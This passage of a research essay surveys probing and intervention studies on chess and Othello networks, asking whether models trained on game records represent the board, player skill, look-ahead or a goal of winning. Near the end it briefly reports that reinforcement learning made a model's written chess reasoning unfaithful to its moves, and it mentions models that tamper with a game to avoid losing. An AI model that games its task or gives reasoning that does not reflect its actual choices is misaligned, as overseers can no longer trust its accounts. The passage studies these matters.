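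Simple probes, which use only weighted sums, got at least 20 percent of squares wrong on Othello-GPT, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got only 1.7 percent wrong. The researchers used these probes to flip single discs in the network's activations, then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edits cut the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. They also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data contained such a board, so the network can't have memorized what to play there.

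Nobody in these games was trying to win, so even an accurate board model in a chess network is no evidence that the network has a goal of winning.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found out why the simple probes had failed. Othello-GPT codes each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. This suits a network that predicts both sides' moves, because the same rules then apply at every turn. But a black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, so no fixed weighted sum of the activations can give its colour. Simple probes trained to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" are accurate. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) note in *MetaOthello* that this discovery also made it possible to edit the model's internal board just by adding a list of numbers to the activations.

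A program that only lists legal moves has to track which pieces belong to which side, and the network trained on random games also codes the board this way. The coding therefore doesn't show that a network is trying to win for whichever side is to move, though a network with that goal would need the same information.

### Why did human Othello games give a worse board?

Li and colleagues also trained a network on four fifths of a set of about 140,000 Othello games, mostly from championships, and kept the rest for testing. The network's most probable move was illegal 5.17 percent of the time, and the best probes got 9.4 percent of squares wrong. People disagree about why a network trained on expert games had a worse board model than one trained on random play.

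One explanation, raised in online discussion of the results, is that a model of good play can ignore whatever doesn't affect good moves. Random players may choose any legal move, so a network that predicts them has to track every square that affects legality, while experts choose from a much smaller set. Karvonen suspected a simpler cause, that there were too few human games. The random data contained more than 140 times as many.

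The illegal moves favour Karvonen's explanation. A network that ignored only the irrelevant parts of the board should still make legal moves, but this one often didn't. Chess-GPT is also a fairly direct test of the explanation, because it learned from human games but had about 120 times as many as the larger of the two championship collections. Its board model was very accurate.

The other explanation may still be partly right. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that a network trained on good games cannot tell illegal moves from terrible ones, because its data contains neither. It can learn that players never move the queen to a certain square without learning whether the rules forbid the move.

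### The board inside Chess-GPT

Karvonen's best probes read 99.6 percent of squares correctly from Chess-GPT. This sounds close to perfect, but a chessboard has 64 squares. If the errors were independent, the probability of reading a whole position correctly would be

0.996^64 ≈ 0.77,

so about a quarter of positions would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster, since a probe that places a knight on the wrong square gets two squares wrong at once. If they always came in such pairs, only about one position in eight would contain an error. Some of the errors may also belong to the probe and not to the network.

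The readings were most accurate at the 12th of the 16 layers, and at the sixth of eight in a smaller version. The networks thus use most of their layers to work out the position. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposes an algorithm for how a similar network does this.

Karvonen found the piece that Chess-GPT was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and deleted it from the activations by subtracting the numbers that the probe associates with that piece on that square, leaving the game record unchanged. He then checked whether the network's moves, five in each of 5,000 test positions, were legal on a board without that piece. Without the edit, only about 41 percent were legal, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92 percent.

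Karvonen's edit was crude, since deleting the pawn also made the probes read the other white pawns less clearly. Choosing the best edit strength for each move raised the share of legal moves to about 98 percent, so some of the failures came from the editing method rather than the network's board model.

Balogh and Jelasity, by contrast, trained 24 chess networks and found that in most of them the board a probe could read had little to do with the next move. When they made the networks play illegal moves, the probe had usually read the board well enough to rule those moves out. For example, in one test of the network trained on Lichess games to predict the next token, about four fifths of the illegal moves were illegal even on the board the probe read.

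The two results may be compatible. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, where a network has almost finished choosing its move. Karvonen also edited single layers of the eight-layer network. When he edited the fifth layer, 86 percent of its moves were legal, compared with 43 percent when he edited the last, which was hardly more than with no edit. A network would behave this way if it used its representation of the board in the middle layers and only carried the information along afterwards. Balogh and Jelasity's probes also classified pieces as white or black instead of "mine" or "yours", which may have made them less accurate at showing what the networks use.

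### Where the board model fails

A network's board model can be inaccurate in unusual games, even if the network uses it. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with an adversary that plays White and picks the legal move after which the network gives the most probability to an illegal reply. The network trained on 16 million Lichess games makes legal moves well over 99 percent of the time in ordinary games. But the adversary got it to make an illegal move in just under 40 percent of games that began with the opening of a game from the network's training data.

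| Random moves by each player before the adversary took over | Games with an illegal move |
|---|---|
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 79% |
| 30 | 86% |

All 24 networks were vulnerable to this adversary. A network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97 percent of games, so training on random games does not guarantee a better board model in chess. Balogh and Jelasity think the networks trained on human games seem more robust than they are, because their sensible moves lead back to familiar positions.

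In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million human games to output the exact position after every move, including details such as castling rights. Because the networks were trained on positions directly, the results don't depend on what a network needs for predicting moves. Beyond about 18 million parameters, larger networks did little better on new human games. On games of random legal moves, even the largest networks, with about 43 million parameters, still made errors, which differed between network designs. So unusual games are hard to follow even for a network trained on the correct positions.

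These failures make it harder to test whether a network has a goal, though they are not evidence against one. A game unlike anything in the training data would best show whether the network chooses moves in order to win or repeats familiar play. But its board model is least reliable in such games.

Chawla and colleagues studied what happens when the rules are uncertain by training networks on random games from pairs of Othello variants. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Many sequences of moves are legal under both sets of rules but lead to different boards, so the network often can't tell which game it is predicting. The best prediction then mixes the predictions for the two games, just as in chess it mixes those for beginners and experts.

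The networks used much the same board model for both games. Probes trained on one game could be used to edit the networks' model of the board in the other almost as well as probes trained on that game. A small group of components in the fourth and fifth of eight layers estimated which rules applied and adjusted the prediction to match. At first, the network divided its probability about equally between moves that only the ordinary rules allowed and moves that only the variant allowed. Changing the activity of these components could raise the ordinary rules' share to 68 percent or lower it to 1 percent.

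A network can therefore keep one model of the board and separately compute how to use it. A network trained on both chess and antichess might store the players' aim in a similar switch, which researchers could then find and flip. These Othello variants differ only in their rules, and the games were random, so the experiment doesn't show whether networks represent aims.

### Estimating how strong the players are

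Chess-GPT never received the players' ratings, so Karvonen tested whether it had inferred their strength from the moves. He trained a probe on the model's activations between turns 25 and 35, by which time the moves give some evidence of a player's skill. The probe classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

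He chose two groups that are far apart because the exact rating is much harder to read. A probe that estimated White's rating was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 on an untrained network. That is still a large error, since most players in the data were within a few hundred points of each other. The network therefore has a rough model of the players' strength, at least by the middle of a game.

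The board was easiest to read in the middle and later layers, and the players' strength in the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and some candidate moves while estimating the players' strength, then uses that estimate near the final layer to choose among the moves.

Karvonen had Chess-GPT play Stockfish's lowest level from positions reached by 20 random moves. Its win rate, which counts a draw as half a win, fell from about 70 percent to 17 percent. In a blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, he explains that this drop need not reflect a poor understanding of chess, because people who open with 20 random moves are probably weak players and a good predictor should predict more bad moves from them. When he applied the skill probe to 4,000 such games, it classified 99.4 percent of the players as weak.

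The probe's result is not conclusive here, because the probe was trained on ordinary games and had only two possible outputs, so it might classify any bizarre position as weak play. Karvonen therefore also changed the network's activations directly. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players. This gives a list of 512 numbers for each layer, called a skill vector. Adding it to the activations should make the network predict as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

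| Network and starting position | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-GPT, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Chess-GPT, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller network, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller network, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games that began with random moves, adding the skill vector raised Chess-GPT's win rate to 43 percent, recovering about half of what it had lost. The true recovery may be larger, because random moves often leave one side far ahead. This pulls any player's results towards 50 percent, so even a network playing at full strength might not win 70 percent of these games.

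The edit only added a vector, a fixed list of numbers that was the same in every position, so most of the ability must already have been in the network. The vector probably didn't help mainly by giving the network a more accurate board, because Karvonen added it only in the last five layers, when the network had largely finished working out the position.

This is better evidence than Carlini's puzzles, which couldn't show whether a model was imitating weak players or had lost track of the board. In Chess-GPT, imitation explains at least a good part of the drop. Losing track of the board may well explain some of the rest, since random openings badly affected the networks that Balogh and Jelasity tested.

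### What the skill vector says about winning

Chess-GPT left half of its ability unused when the opening looked amateurish, and it played better once the edit made the players look stronger. One would expect this from a network that predicts the moves of whichever players seem to be in the game. A program with a fixed goal of winning would use its full ability however the opening looked. In the blog post, Karvonen writes that the larger network may do better when it is "trying" to win (quotation marks in the original) instead of imitating a weak player, but imitating a strong player would produce the same results.

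However, the skill vector could hardly have revealed a goal even if the network had one. Karvonen subtracted the network's average activations for weak players from those for strong players, which cancelled out anything common to both groups, including any representation of their shared goal of winning.

The experiment also leaves open whether the network has a model of winning. If the network combines each move's chance of winning with the player's strength, as in the formula with β, adding the skill vector would raise β, and the network would choose winning moves more often. But a network with no model of winning, which only stored separate habits for strong and weak players, would also improve, because the vector would switch it to the strong players' habits.

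Two 2026 studies looked more closely at this in the Maia networks, which receive the board and the players' ratings directly and so are not transcript-only models.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes' accuracy was about 96 percent and hardly changed with the rating. At the lowest ratings, Maia-2 predicted a move that left a threat unanswered even though a probe could still detect the threat in its activations.

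The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves, and left the rest of Maia-2 unchanged. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. This result calls for caution because they had picked positions where the network found the best move at high ratings, and the new layer learned from the correct answers in similar positions. But a last layer trained only on activations from the highest rating setting also worked well at the lower ones. The network's activations therefore contained the information needed for the better move even when it predicted the blunder.

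The rating can also change how the network computes its answer. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off each of the 128 attention heads in a version of Maia-3, one at a time, at ratings from 700 to 2500. Attention heads are the components that combine information from different squares. At higher ratings, moves depended more on heads in later layers. The shift was largest for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, but it also occurred for quiet moves and blunders. A higher rating therefore does more than make the network give more probability to the moves it already ranks highest.

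Neither study shows that a transcript-only model works this way. Maia-3 also has a separate output for the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and representing who is winning is directly useful for computing them.

### A map of won and lost positions

The most direct evidence about winning in a model trained only on game transcripts comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose networks outplayed the weak players they learned from. The researchers used t-SNE to plot the last layer's activations for many positions on a flat map, where positions with similar activations appear close together. They coloured each point by White's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish. Positions where one side was clearly winning tended to lie near each other, away from the openings. They conclude that the network had learned something about who is ahead, although its training included no evaluations.

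The map is weak evidence that the network represents who is winning. Zhang and colleagues also coloured it by the length of the game so far, and found that positions with a clear winner tend to come from longer games. A network that tracked only the move number or the number of pieces left could produce a similar map. They also describe a region where strongly winning positions for the two colours lie together, which would fit a network that separates decided games from open ones without representing which side is winning.

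A probe trained to read Stockfish's evaluation would be more precise, but it could mislead in a different way. A player's material advantage is a weighted sum of the pieces, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on. If simple probes can read each piece from the activations, a simple probe can also add up the pieces' values. It would predict the winner fairly well from any network with a good board model, including one trained on random games.

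Balogh and Jelasity's networks suggest a way to check this. One could train the same evaluation probe on a network that learned from human games and on one that learned from random games, using positions with equal material. If the probe did clearly better on the network that learned from human games, then predicting the moves of people who wanted to win would have taught that network something about winning, beyond where the pieces are.

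The best thing to look for may be an estimate of what will happen between the two players, rather than Stockfish's evaluation, because that estimate helps a model predict the game. These can be quite different. If White can win only by finding 12 perfect moves, Stockfish evaluates the position as won, but a good predictor of beginners' games would give each side about even chances.

### What the written result teaches

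Zhang and colleagues' networks had to predict the result at the end of each record, but this can often be done without evaluating the position. The player who moved last wins if the game ends in checkmate, and usually if it ends in a resignation or a loss on time, because people tend to resign on their own turn and can run out of time only then. A network that always predicted a win for the last player to move would be right about most decisive games.

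It is harder to predict when the record will stop. After every move, the network has to give some probability to the result appearing next instead of another move. Suppose that games last 80 moves, counting both players' moves, and that the network gives the game a 1 in 80 chance of ending after each one. Its total loss for this part of the prediction is

−79 log(79/80) − log(1/80) ≈ 5.4 nats.

Now suppose that games only end once one side is clearly losing, which is the case for the last 20 moves or so. A network that recognises this can rule out an ending before then and give it a 1 in 20 chance after each later move. Its loss is

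−19 log(19/20) − log(1/20) ≈ 4.0 nats.

Predicting when players resign reduces the loss by 1.4 nats per game, twice the 0.69 nats from predicting which of two equally likely players wins. So the timing of resignations puts more training pressure on a network to represent lost positions than the result does. Consistent with this, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct wrote "1-0" in Acher's games mainly when White was far ahead. But a network only needs to detect that the game is lopsided, and it could do that partly from the move number or the material.

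Networks also learn what checkmate is from ordinary notation, which marks a check with "+" and a checkmate with "#". When Anna's bishop captures on f7, the next character is "+", and when her queen captures there, it is "#". To predict this character, a network has to tell whether the king can escape. Balogh and Jelasity's networks are not trained to make this prediction, because their notation gives only the squares a piece leaves and reaches.

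However, the "#" that marks checkmate comes after the move, and the result comes at the end of the record. A network could recognise a checkmate once it has written "Qxf7" and still have chosen the capture for some other reason. Training on these characters can give a network a model of winning that plays no part in its choice of moves.

### The missing intervention

The closest thing to a test of why a transcript-only model prefers some moves comes from Othello. Li and colleagues altered each network's internal representation of the board one disc at a time and measured how much each change reduced the probability of the network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, almost the only discs that mattered were those that made the move legal, while many others also mattered in the network trained on championship games. The second network's choices thus depended on features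 of the whole board, as an expert's would. But they showed this only for example positions, in a network whose board representation was hard to read, and did not test whether those features were related to winning.

Karvonen probed and edited a chess model's representations of the board and the players' strength, but not of the position's evaluation or the game's result. Zhang and colleagues made their map without changing any activations. No intervention has yet shown that a model trained only on game transcripts uses a representation of winning to choose its moves.

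Karvonen's method of deleting pieces could provide a first test. In Anna's position, Black's own queen on d8 blocks the king's only escape. If a researcher deleted that queen from the network's internal board, White's queen and bishop would still aim at f7, but the queen's capture there would be check, not checkmate. A network with a working model of checkmate should then write "+" after the capture instead of "#".

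To test how a network chooses moves, a researcher could use positions where a move is good only because it mates, such as a queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose the queen for nothing. The researcher would edit the network's activations to represent the king as having an escape square, then check whether the network still predicted the sacrifice. If it stopped predicting the sacrifice across many kinds of mate, including unfamiliar ones, that would be good evidence that it chooses moves by whether they win. However, a network that only predicts strong players would also have to stop, because strong players don't sacrifice a queen for nothing.

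## Networks trained on evaluations or on winning

McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, imagines two chess systems. The first learns from a large database of grandmaster games and predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The second also learns from games it generates through its own exploration, and it chooses the move with the highest probability of winning. Both output a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor. McGoldrick intends the comparison to apply to today's chatbots, which developers first train on existing text and then reward for good results on tasks that a program can check. Downes (2026) found the comparison convincing.

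A small calculation shows how differently the two kinds of training act on the same network. A network gives each move a score and converts the scores into probabilities p(m). Let q(m) be the proportion of players in the records who choose the move m, and v(m) the chance of winning after it. Training on records changes a move's score in proportion to

q(m) − p(m),

while training on wins changes it, on average, in proportion to

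p(m) (v(m) − V),

where V = Σ p(m) v(m) is the network's overall chance of winning from the position.

In the earlier example, players choose move A 90 percent of the time and then win half their games, and choose move B 10 percent of the time and then win 80 percent. If a network already predicts these players exactly, the first expression is zero for both moves, and training on more records of the same kind does not change the network. V is 0.53, so the second expression is −0.027 for A and +0.027 for B. Training on wins therefore shifts probability towards B until the network almost always plays it.

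McGoldrick's two systems also learn from different games and choose their moves by different rules. Because the systems are imaginary, we can learn from comparing them about kinds of training, but not about what a trained network contains. Experiments with real networks separate some of these differences.

### Three targets for one kind of network

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, varied what a network learns to predict. They took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish evaluate each position, and each legal move in it, for a twentieth of a second. They converted Stockfish's scores into chances of winning with the formula

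win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × score)),

where the score is in hundredths of a pawn, so that 311 becomes 76 percent.

The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on one of three targets. Some networks learned to predict the value of a position, and the program tries every legal move and picks the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest chance of winning. Others learned to predict the value of a move, and the program picks the move with the highest value. The rest learned to predict which move Stockfish rated best, and the program plays the most probable one. The paper calls this last method behavioural cloning, but unlike Maia, which copied people, these networks copied an engine. All the networks received the current position instead of the game record.

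The main comparison used networks with 9 million parameters and the positions from a million games.

| Training target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Rating lead, same games | Rating lead, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | 492 | 252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 58.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

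The ratings come from matches between the three programs, and the leads are over the program that copies Stockfish's moves.

Much of the advantage of predicting move values came from having more data. Each position has one value and one best move, but each legal move has its own value, so a million games gave about 1.6 billion examples of move values and about 55 million of each of the other targets. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three networks on 40 million examples, the lead over predicting the best move fell by about half, and predicting position values worked as well as predicting move values.

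The network trained to copy Stockfish's best move still trailed by about 250 points. The researchers' main explanation is that a best move carries little information. If the best move wins 80 percent of the time, the label is the same whether the next best move wins 79 percent of the time or loses at once. They suspect the network would largely catch up if it learned from Stockfish's preferences over all the moves, but they did not test this.

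The programs also differ in how often they run their networks. In Anna's position, White has 43 legal moves, so a program that relies on values runs its network 43 times, while the program that copies Stockfish runs it once. With position values, this is a one-move-deep search that the researchers wrote themselves. Part of the value-based programs' lead could come from this extra computation.

Training on any of the three targets lowers the network's prediction error, as training on game records does, and doesn't reward the network for winning. The networks that predict values must have a model of winning, because they learn to output estimates of it, but the aim of winning comes from the rule that picks the move with the best value. If the rule picked the move with the lowest value instead, the same weights would help the program lose.

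This would work much less well with the network that copies Stockfish, because its training never distinguished a poor move from a terrible one. When the researchers ranked all legal moves by its probabilities, the ranking correlated with Stockfish's at only 0.116, compared with 0.259 for the network that predicts move values. So a network can choose many good moves while representing little about how good the other moves are.

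The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict move values and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 percent of a larger set of puzzles, compared with 66.5 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

Training on evaluations still left a network weaker in unfamiliar games. A network with 9 million parameters had a rating of 2054 against other programs in standard chess, but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. This network had no weak players to imitate, and it received the exact position, so it could not lose track of the board. Neither problem explains the drop, which probably happened because the positions were too unlike its training data. That may also explain some of the weak play of transcript-only models in unfamiliar games.

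### Won games that the program fails to win

The program that plays by these values is weak at choosing between winning moves when it is far ahead. If Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and the researchers recorded all such positions as a 100 percent chance of winning. Mate in one and mate in ten therefore have the same value. The networks also sort chances of winning into groups, 128 of them in the largest network. In that network, any lead of more than about 13 pawns falls into the top group under the conversion formula, along with every forced mate.

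In one game against a person rated 2145, the program could have forced mate in three moves with a knight check. It played a different knight check that forced mate in five. That check would still have won if followed up correctly, but the program keeps no memory of its earlier moves, so it may choose a different winning plan on each turn. Ruoss and colleagues report that it sometimes fails to win such games and may even lose them, because small chances of a mistake add up. If the risk of a serious mistake were 1 percent per move, the program would have a 95 percent chance of avoiding one over five moves and about a 61 percent chance over 50.

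A network could predict values perfectly and still never win. Suppose a program always plays the move with the highest predicted value. This leads it to winning positions, but once it is there, every move that keeps the win has the same value, so the program might just move a rook back and forth. After each move, the network correctly gives the position a value of 100 percent, because Stockfish could still win from there. Eventually the game ends in a draw under the rule that limits how long players can go without a capture or a pawn move. The values were correct for a perfect player, but they did not predict what this program would do.

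The researchers added two rules to reduce the problem. If a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw, the program lowers the move's value to 50 percent. If the five best moves all have values above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation agrees, the program plays the one Stockfish rates highest. Stockfish, which searches for mate, therefore helps finish games that the network is already winning.

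The weakness may also help explain why the largest network was rated 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. People tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on, so the network has to finish the win. The researchers also suggest that the two rating pools are mismatched and that programs can punish tactical mistakes more severely.

### How winning enters Leela's training

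Leela Chess Zero (Leela) uses AlphaZero's training method. During a training game, the network provides a policy and a value for the current position. A search then tries continuations, spending more time on moves that the policy favours or that lead to good values. The search usually produces better move preferences than the network's original policy. After the game, training adjusts the policy towards the search's preferences and the value towards the result. The improved network then plays more games.

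Game results train the network's value estimates, and those estimates guide the search that trains its policy, so winning affects both. The program also learns from games it plays itself, unlike the model in the DeepMind study, which learned from evaluations it did not produce. If the program played aimlessly in won positions and drew, its value estimates for those positions would fall, and the search would begin to avoid them.

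Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero and Leela in three ways. In the first, the program played the move with the highest probability under its policy. In the second, it evaluated the position after every legal move and played the move with the best value. In the third, the full program ran with a short search.

| Program | Policy only | Value only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
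| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

These ratings come from a tournament among the programs and are not comparable with Lichess ratings. In both cases, with the same training, the program played better when it chose moves by value than when it used the policy alone, and much better when it searched. The policy alone is the closest counterpart to a transcript-only model, since it picks a move without explicit search. Researchers have therefore examined whether Leela's network does something like a search internally.

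### Evidence of look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a Leela network with 109 million parameters and 15 layers. The network has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could change what it had computed about one square and leave the rest alone.

They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500. They removed the easy ones by discarding every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave more than 10 percent probability to any of the solver's moves. They also required Leela to give each of these moves at least 50 percent, since there is no reason to expect a correct plan inside a network that fails the puzzle. Finally, the small network had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, so that only one continuation was likely.

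In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then mates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the mate is the third move. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the mate that follows, its activations on h4 should affect that choice even though no piece is moving there yet.

To test this, they made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the solution. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the small network. They then used activation patching, running Leela on the original puzzle but replacing its activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed puzzle.

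In the tenth layer, patching the square of the third move was enough, on average, to lower the probability of the right first move from 50 to about 13 percent. Apart from the square of the first move and the square where the researchers had changed the board, no other square mattered nearly as much. The most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 percent.

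The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. They zeroed the single number that controls this connection, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop in the right move's probability from 50 to 18 percent. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. When the third move was a rook move, for instance, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece had an effect of the same size in 60 percent of the longer puzzles.

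Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's activations. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights, so the activations encode a future move quite precisely.

The selection of puzzles limits how far these results extend. Jenner and colleagues chose positions that were hard to solve by familiar patterns, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83 percent of their puzzles, compared with 47 percent before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The researchers also followed only one line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares several plans, as a search does.

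### Longer lines and a missed mate

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for longer plans in the same network. Activations on the square of the fifth move often affected the network's choice of first move. The seventh move, the solver's fourth, seems to be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead. A probe predicted that move more accurately from this network than from a random one, but its accuracy was low.

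Cruz also collected 609 positions in which the network divided its probability about evenly between two good lines. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it weighed the later consequences of both. The head that carried information back from future moves was especially important when the line ended in checkmate, while another head mattered more in lines that did not. But Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. A network could learn that certain arrangements of pieces usually make a sacrifice work and store the relevant squares, without working through the moves in order.

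Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They trained additional layers to approximate each part of the network with features, which are components that are active on only a few squares and often have a recognisable meaning. One feature marks the player's own pawns, and another marks squares that an enemy rook defends along a row. In the last layer, one feature is active mainly in positions that the network evaluates as very good for the player to move, and another is active mainly in positions it evaluates as very bad. The researchers could trace how the network reached a move by changing features and observing the effects.

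In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and gave a pawn capture with check 35.8 percent. Lin and colleagues traced the mating move's low probability to White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. The probability rose to 91.7 percent when they removed the pawn from the board, and to 90.6 percent when they left the pawn in place but removed the feature that represents it. Even a network trained on the results of a search for wins can therefore rank another move above mate in one, so missing a mate does not show that a transcript-only model lacks a goal of winning.

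The researchers also edited the network so that it represented h7 as defended by a black rook, and the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 percent. No one has yet done a similar experiment on models trained only on transcripts. But a rook that defends h7 could also capture the queen, so the probability might have fallen because the move seemed to lose a queen, not because it no longer won the game. Giving the king an escape square instead would distinguish between these explanations.

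### Looking ahead to predict

The network that Jenner and colleagues examined learned by predicting the results of searches by an earlier Leela model, not by playing its own games. Those searches examined future moves and favoured the ones that led to wins, so representing good future moves would have made their results easier to predict. People also look ahead, but human game records contain many moves by players who looked only one move ahead or at the wrong line, so learning to look ahead could improve predictions much less. Leela also receives the board directly and can use all its layers to choose a move, while a transcript-only model has to use some of its layers to work out where the pieces are.

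The three studies of Leela show that a network can look ahead, at least in some positions, in a single pass from input to output. This weakens the claim, from the exchange with Branwen, that move predictors must rely on something like intuition. But none of the studies tested a transcript-only model, so they don't show whether training on human games also leads a network to look ahead.

Finding look-ahead in a model trained only on game transcripts would not show what the model uses it for. The model might calculate a combination only to predict whether the players will find it. A network trained on antichess could look just as far ahead for ways to lose its pieces.

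Look-ahead can help a model pursue a goal of winning, but by itself it does not favor any particular result. Training connected Leela's look-ahead to winning, because the network learned to predict the results of a program's search for wins.

### Language models rewarded for chess

General-purpose language models can go through both kinds of training, one after the other, as in McGoldrick's comparison. The reinforcement learning can reward something other than winning a game. In 2025, researchers trained versions of the language models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 to choose chess moves, and a separate chess network graded each move by the estimated chance of winning after it. These grades provide more information than a reward for the best move alone, but the model learns from the other network's judgement of one move at a time. Like the DeepMind networks, a model trained this way could learn which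 moves keep a won position without learning to finish the game.

Chess puzzles are another source of rewards. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, 2026) follows chess language models from training on human games to later training on puzzles, so researchers studying goals can compare the same model before and after the puzzles. But puzzles are a biased sample of chess, because each position was selected for having a solution. A model can therefore earn rewards by favoring striking moves such as sacrifices and checks. The same habit could lose an ordinary game, where most positions have no such solution.

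*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2025) compared different kinds of training data given to a language model before reinforcement learning on chess. Reinforcement learning was effective and led to the strongest play when the model had first been trained to output the best move directly. In that case, however, reinforcement learning also made the model's reasoning unfaithful, meaning that what it wrote did not fit the move it chose.

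This result is expected if the reward depends only on the move. A model that writes a muddled analysis and then plays the best move earns as much as one whose analysis supports the move. The result also makes a model's written analysis weaker evidence about its goals. The model might write that a move wins a rook and then play something else, or find a winning move by a process that the text leaves out. The same caution applies to the written reasoning of models that tamper with a game to avoid losing.

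Some language models that play well get their strength from a chess engine. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a system that researchers at Princeton released in October 2026. In Queen, a network from Leela processes the position, and a small language model uses the network's output to write a move and the reasons for it.

| System | Rating |
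|---|---|
| Leela network alone | 2987 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Queen without the Leela network | 514 |

Without the Leela network, the language model lost all 32 of its games. Combining the two let the system explain moves in words but made it 290 points weaker than the Leela network alone, which corresponds to an expected score of 16 percent against that network. Queen's strong play is therefore weak evidence that its language model has learned to pursue a win, because its ability to find winning moves comes almost entirely from a network that learned from Leela's search.

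## Tests for whether a system pursues a win

Someone playing against a chess program can often predict its moves by assuming it is trying to win. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this was reason enough to treat a program as having goals. He distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one traces the signals through the machine, which works in principle but would take far too long. From the design stance, one works out the move from the program's instructions, assuming the machine runs them correctly. From the intentional stance, one works out the best move for a player who wants to checkmate and knows where the pieces are, and expects the computer to play it.

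Dennett wrote that the best chess computers were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent did better by treating the machine like an intelligent person. Dennett thought doubts about whether the machine really had desires were misplaced, because the predictions are the same whatever one calls those states.

By this standard, a model trained on game transcripts alone counts as wanting to win only if that assumption predicts its moves better than the alternatives do. The assumption predicts its moves well in ordinary games. But when White moved its king out on move 2, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did the same, which nobody would expect from a player trying to win. The assumption that the model plays what people usually play predicts this move and most of its moves in ordinary games.

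Dennett also heard a program's designer say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." That aim was not written anywhere in the rival program. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways this could happen. The program might follow an instruction to move the queen early without representing it as something to reason about, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. Or it might have no instruction about the queen but use weak tactics in the centre that let good opponents draw the queen out, in which case, Cummins notes, the aim is really the opponents'.

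A chess network could tend to choose winning moves because of how training set its weights, without representing the aim of winning. This tendency would still be a goal if a goal is a lasting disposition, but a researcher who searched the network's activations for a representation of the goal might not find one. A network that wins many games only because its opponents blunder would not have a goal even in this sense.

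### Steering past obstacles

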